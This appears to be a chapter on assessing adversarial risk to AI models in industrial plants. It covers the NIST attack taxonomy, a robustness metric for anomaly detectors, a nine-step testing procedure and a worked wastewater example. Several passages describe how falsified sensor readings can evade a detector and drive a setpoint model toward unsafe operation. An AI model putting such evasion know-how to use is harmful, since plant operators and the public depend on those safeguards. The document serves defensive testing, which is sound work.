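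An operator can use a map of zones and conduits to work out which channels an intruder could falsify from a given position, but only if the map includes the AI system. Thermos (2026), in *Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?*, argues that data pipelines, stored models and operator screens belong in the security architecture as soon as they influence operating decisions.

NIST's catalogue, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks on AI by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to make the model unusable, make it give wrong outputs or extract information from it. Extraction matters in a plant because someone with a copy of the model can practise an attack without setting off an alarm. The catalogue lists six capabilities, shown here with illustrative plant examples.

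| Capability | Example in a plant |
|---|---|
| Control of live input data | An intruder falsifies readings on their way to the model |
| Control of training data | An intruder edits old readings in the historian |
| Control of labels | A contractor changes which past periods count as faults |
| Control of the model | A supplier's update contains an altered model |
| Control of source code | Someone tampers with a library used in training |
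| Query access | An intruder submits readings and observes the answers |

The catalogue places grey-box attacks between white-box and black-box attacks. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows, for example, the type of model but not its parameters. This probably describes many industrial intruders, who may have stolen historian data and read the vendor's brochure.

The catalogue covers all kinds of AI, so it treats control of live data as a single capability. Plant engineers have to divide it further, because one falsified thermometer and a falsified link carrying 50 channels are very different threats. The threat also depends on whether the PLC receives the same false values as the model. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the use.

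### The Murcia robustness measure

Neither framework measures how easily a particular model fails. In *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues from the University of Murcia and partner institutions proposed a way to measure this for industrial detectors.

They begin with a problem that ordinary tests ignore. Suppose an attacker closes a valve to cut off a district's water and then alters the valve data to avoid an alarm. If the alteration goes so far that it opens the valve again, the detector stays silent, but the water is flowing and the attack has failed. A test that counts this as a success underrates the detector or misjudges how much change an attack needs. The method therefore has four steps:

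1. Train the detector, along with several "support models" of a different type that only separate normal from abnormal data.
2. Alter each abnormal sample until the detector classifies it as normal.
3. Discard the altered samples that most support models also classify as normal, on the assumption that they have become harmless.
4. Calculate the empirical robustness (ER) from the *N* samples that remain.

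ER = (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖ / ‖xᵢ‖

Here xᵢ is an original abnormal sample and x′ᵢ is its altered version. An ER of 0.6 means the change was on average 60% as large as the sample. A higher ER means the detector is more robust.

Perales Gómez and colleagues tested two neural networks on 17 TEP faults, which stood in for attacks. Each sample held five consecutive readings from 52 channels. The attacker knew the model and could alter every channel in up to 100 steps of 0.005 standard deviations, stopping as soon as the detector misclassified the sample. A random forest and a gradient boosting model served as support models.

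| | Convolutional network | Recurrent network (LSTM) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score on clean data | 0.976 | 0.929 |
| Altered samples that passed as normal, of 4 million | 3,007,479 | 2,652,192 |
| Share of these discarded as harmless | 15% | 10% |
| Median ER | 1.110 | 0.601 |

By this measure, the convolutional network is nearly twice as robust. A second measure, which estimates the smallest change that can alter a model's output, was also twice as high for this network. Without the filter in step 3, both networks would have appeared about twice as robust.

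An operator should be careful with this result, though, because ER averages only over attacks that succeeded. The convolutional network appeared stronger because it needed larger changes, but within the limit of 100 steps the attack succeeded against it on 75% of samples, compared with 66% for the LSTM. An operator who expects attackers to use all 100 steps would prefer the LSTM.

The percentages are also easy to misread. The attack could not move any reading by more than half a standard deviation, so an ER of 60% must refer to standardized readings, where zero is the channel's average. If a temperature averages 120 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, a reading of 121 °C becomes 0.5. A 60% change in that value is 0.3, or 0.6 °C, which is well within the error an ageing thermometer might have.

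The filter in step 3 suits attacks in which the altered values also reach the equipment. If the attacker falsifies only the copy sent to the detector, the valve stays closed even if the data look normal. The filter would then discard a perfect replay as harmless, although it is the most effective way to hide the attack. Perales Gómez and colleagues name the choice of support models as their method's most critical limitation, because different choices can lead to different results. Their support models had F1 scores of only 0.78 and 0.84, lower than those of the detectors whose failures they were used to assess.

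The method is still useful for comparing candidate models under identical conditions. To estimate the threat to a plant, the operator also needs to know how often attacks succeed within a realistic limit and what happens to the process when they succeed.

### A procedure in nine steps

The following procedure combines the guidance and both frameworks with the lessons from the experiments. An operator can stop after the first step if it shows that a wrong output could do little harm. For example, a model that suggests when to grease a spare pump does not need an adversarial test.

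The first step is to list what the model reads and what it can change. For each input channel, the list gives the instrument, the route to the model and anything else that receives the same value. For each output, it records whether the value goes to a screen, an alarm or a PLC. It should also name the supplier that hosts and updates the model. Many operators would have to find this out first, since for about a quarter of their AI systems, respondents to the SANS survey did not know whether the system could send commands.

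**2. Define the attackers.** Each definition needs to state which channels the attacker can reach and how much they know. A useful set is an intruder with access to a single instrument, an intruder on the link between the PLCs and the model, and an insider who also has a copy of the model. Systems-theoretic process analysis, the method behind Blakely's nine attack patterns, is a way to work out how each control action could become unsafe. Starting from unsafe actions keeps the list of attacks focused on harm, whereas starting from known hacking methods may miss the most harmful false reading.

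**3. Perturbation budgets should be set in engineering units.** Each channel needs its own limit, in degrees, metres or kilopascals. In Blakely's TEP data, the highest permitted rate of change differed between channels by a factor of 5,201. The process description supplied value limits for only two of the 53 channels, so the other limits came from past readings. An engineer who knows the process should check such limits, because they will be too narrow if the data come from a year of unusually steady operation. For a concealment attack, the budget is the largest false value that the plant's other checks would let through, even if it is far from the true value.

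**4. Test attacks should be physically plausible and tailored to the defence.** Testing should start with simple attacks, such as a frozen value, a slow drift or a replay, because real attackers often prefer them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial fraud detector was unsure about. They found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by calculation. Later attacks should keep the physical balances intact and target the actual defence. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a study that broke 13 published defences with attacks designed for each one. All of these tests should be run on a simulator or a test bench.

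**5. Measure detection at a fixed false-alarm rate.** The operators choose how many false alarms a day they will tolerate. The engineers should then set the alarm threshold to match, using data recorded after the training data. The results should include the share of attacks detected, the time to the first useful alarm, and the share of readings flagged.

**6. Simulating the physical consequence.** The simulation runs each undetected attack with the controllers active until a safety system, an inspection or an independent measurement would stop the attack. It outputs a quantity such as the highest pressure or the number of hours until a tank overflows.

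**7. Comparison with the plant without the model.** The estimate should count only the harm that the model adds. For example, an attacker who can already overfill a tank by deceiving the PLC does not need the model to do it. The plant may even be safer with the model if it helps operators notice problems they would otherwise miss.

**8. Decide on access, limits and fallback.** Thermos proposes transferring authority to the model in stages, from advice to supervised influence to independent action, and requiring stronger evidence at each stage. The fallback must also be safe after a false alarm.

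**9. Engineers should repeat the tests after every retraining**, supplier update, new instrument or process change. They should keep the old model and attacks so they can see whether the new version is more vulnerable.

### Limits on the setpoints a model may issue

If a model can write to the controls, a limit on its setpoints is the most dependable protection, because it works whether or not anybody detects the attack. The PLC should enforce the limit, because an intruder who takes over the model's server can remove any limit enforced there.

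Limiting how fast the setpoint can change gives operators time to react, but an attacker can still hold it at the worst permitted value for days. Engineers should simulate the process with the setpoint held at each end of its permitted range until the next independent measurement is due. If the process reaches a dangerous state before then, the range is too wide or the measurements are too far apart.

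A narrower range usually costs some of the benefit that justified the model. How much protection is worth paying for depends on the plant.

### A worked deployment

All numbers in this example are illustrative. A wastewater plant blows air into a tank so that bacteria can break down ammonium. The PLC keeps the oxygen level at a fixed setpoint of 2.0 mg/L. The operator wants to add a model that lowers the setpoint when the water contains little ammonium, which would save €40,000 of electricity a year.

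The AI model receives eight channels through a cloud connection, including inflow, oxygen and ammonium, and returns one value, the oxygen setpoint. The setpoint may be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5 mg/L.

The most worrying attacker controls the cloud connection and can falsify all eight channels on their way to the model, but the PLC still receives the true oxygen reading. This attacker has recordings of normal operation but no copy of the model.

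The ammonium analyser has an ordinary error of 0.2 mg/L, and a test that limited the attacker's budget to this error would find almost no danger. But the water normally contains 1.0 mg/L and the plant's permit allows 4.0 mg/L, so an attacker would have to lower the reading by at least 3.0 mg/L to make a permit violation look normal. No other online instrument measures ammonium, so the false reading could not be checked until the laboratory analyses its daily sample.

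The plant's attack detector catches 28 of 30 simple attacks at a threshold that allows one false alarm a week. When the testers also falsify the inflow reading, so that the low ammonium reading looks normal for a quiet night, the detector catches only 3 of 30 and misses the other 90%.

**The physical consequence.** The false readings make the model choose the lowest permitted setpoint. The simulation gives the following results.

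| Lowest setpoint the PLC accepts | Rise in ammonium | Time to reach the permit limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mg/L | 0.5 mg/L an hour | 6 hours |
| 1.2 mg/L | 0.1 mg/L an hour | 30 hours |
| 2.0 mg/L, as without the model | None | Never |

If the minimum is 1.2 mg/L, an attack that starts immediately after a laboratory sample raises ammonium to 3.4 mg/L by the time staff take the next sample. The result arrives two hours later, when ammonium has reached 3.6 mg/L, and the plant can still return to its fixed setpoint in time. If the minimum is 0.5 mg/L, the next sample comes 18 hours too late.

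Without the model, an attacker on the cloud connection could not affect the water, so the model creates this entire risk. Tampering with the oxygen sensor, however, is dangerous even without AI. If the sensor reads 1.5 mg/L too high, the PLC holds the true oxygen level at 0.5 mg/L, and the plant breaches its permit in about six hours. The model might help in this case, because a true ammonium reading would lead it to request more oxygen.

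**The decision.** A breach would cost €1 million. The expected yearly benefit is

saving − chance of an attack in a year × chance that it causes a breach × €1 million

The operator considers three arrangements. In the first, the model has full write access. In the second, a staff member approves every change, which reduces the saving to €35,000. Approval stops only one in three of the otherwise successful attacks, because the staff member sees the same false ammonium reading as the model. In the third, the PLC rejects setpoints below 1.2 mg/L, which reduces the saving to €30,000. The daily sample then prevents nine out of ten breaches, and the rest result from missed samples or slow responses.

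| Arrangement | Chance that an attack causes a breach | Benefit if the yearly chance of an attack is 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full write access | 90% | €39,100 | €31,000 | −€50,000 |
| Operator approves each change | 60% | €34,400 | €29,000 | −€25,000 |
| Minimum of 1.2 mg/L and daily sample | 9% | €29,910 | €29,100 | €21,000 |

Full access is the better choice only if the yearly chance of an attack is below about 1.2%. The next table starts from a 1% chance and changes one input at a time.

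| Input | Range | Benefit of the minimum setpoint compared with full access |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.1% to 10% | €9,190 worse to €71,000 better |
| Cost of a breach | €0.3 million to €3 million | €7,570 worse to €14,300 better |
| Share of attacks the detector misses | 50% to 100% | €5,500 worse to €1,000 worse |
| Share of breaches the sample fails to prevent | 0% to 40% | €1,000 worse to €4,600 worse |

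The chance of an attack affects the result most, and it is the input the operator knows least about. The operator cannot show from the public record that this chance is below 1.2%, and therefore chooses the minimum of 1.2 mg/L. This costs at most €10,000 a year compared with full access, and the benefit stays positive even if attacks are a hundred times as likely as hoped.

As a condition of the decision, the laboratory must take samples at weekends too, because the gap from Friday to Monday is 72 hours and the water would reach the permit limit after 30. The plant must also return to the fixed setpoint of 2.0 mg/L if a sample differs from the analyser by more than 0.5 mg/L or if the cloud connection fails. After each retraining, the engineers must repeat all 60 attacks.

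### Whether network zoning is enough

Some engineers consider most of this work unnecessary. Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, says in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that plants following IEC 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI". The standard's zones allow only the connections that engineers explicitly approve, so they block an embedded model that tries to communicate outside its zone. In the same article, Lee Coffey of the automation company Rockwell argues that AI does not fundamentally change how a plant should manage its security.

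A 2025 IBM study cited by Food Engineering provides evidence that basic controls matter. In the study, 13% of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of those organisations lacked proper access controls for AI. The breaches affected company IT rather than plant equipment, but poor access control would be at least as serious in a plant.

However, zoning does not check whether a permitted message is true. In the wastewater example, the false ammonium readings travel over a connection that the plant must allow because the model cannot work without it. Thermos points out more generally that a system can satisfy important security controls and still give unsafe or misleading recommendations. Thermos writes for Palindrome Technologies, a security testing company that would gain from more testing, but the wastewater example does not depend on the company's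 claims. US government advice has also moved away from trusting the inside of a network. ExecutiveGov reports that in October 2026 the NSA urged owners of defence-related plants to assume that intruders may already be inside their networks.

The case for zoning is still stronger than its critics tend to acknowledge. Good zoning reduces the chance that anyone can falsify the readings, and that chance influenced the wastewater decision more than the quality of the detector did. A plant with weak zoning should probably improve it before paying for adversarial tests. But an operator cannot learn from zoning that a setpoint of 0.5 mg/L leads to a breach in six hours.

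### When the estimate itself may be wrong

Detection rates measured on a simulator may not hold on the plant, as the comparison between TEP and the sodium loop showed, which is a good reason to avoid decisions that depend on a high detection rate. If the wastewater operator assumes that the detector misses every attack, the difference between the two arrangements changes by only €900 a year. Other parts of the estimate depend less on the simulator. The list of channels and connections comes from the real plant, and engineers can check a simulated rise in ammonium by lowering the oxygen setpoint slightly under supervision and taking extra samples.

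A passed test can also create false confidence. If none of 30 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost 10%, because at that rate 30 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. This figure applies only to attacks like those in the test, so people who did not build the defence should design the attacks, and they should have enough time to study the defence.

Attack tests give stronger evidence that a model is vulnerable than that it is safe. If one realistic attack hides a dangerous process state, that is enough reason to refuse the model write access. The operator still needs the setpoint limit and the daily sample even after 30 attacks have failed.
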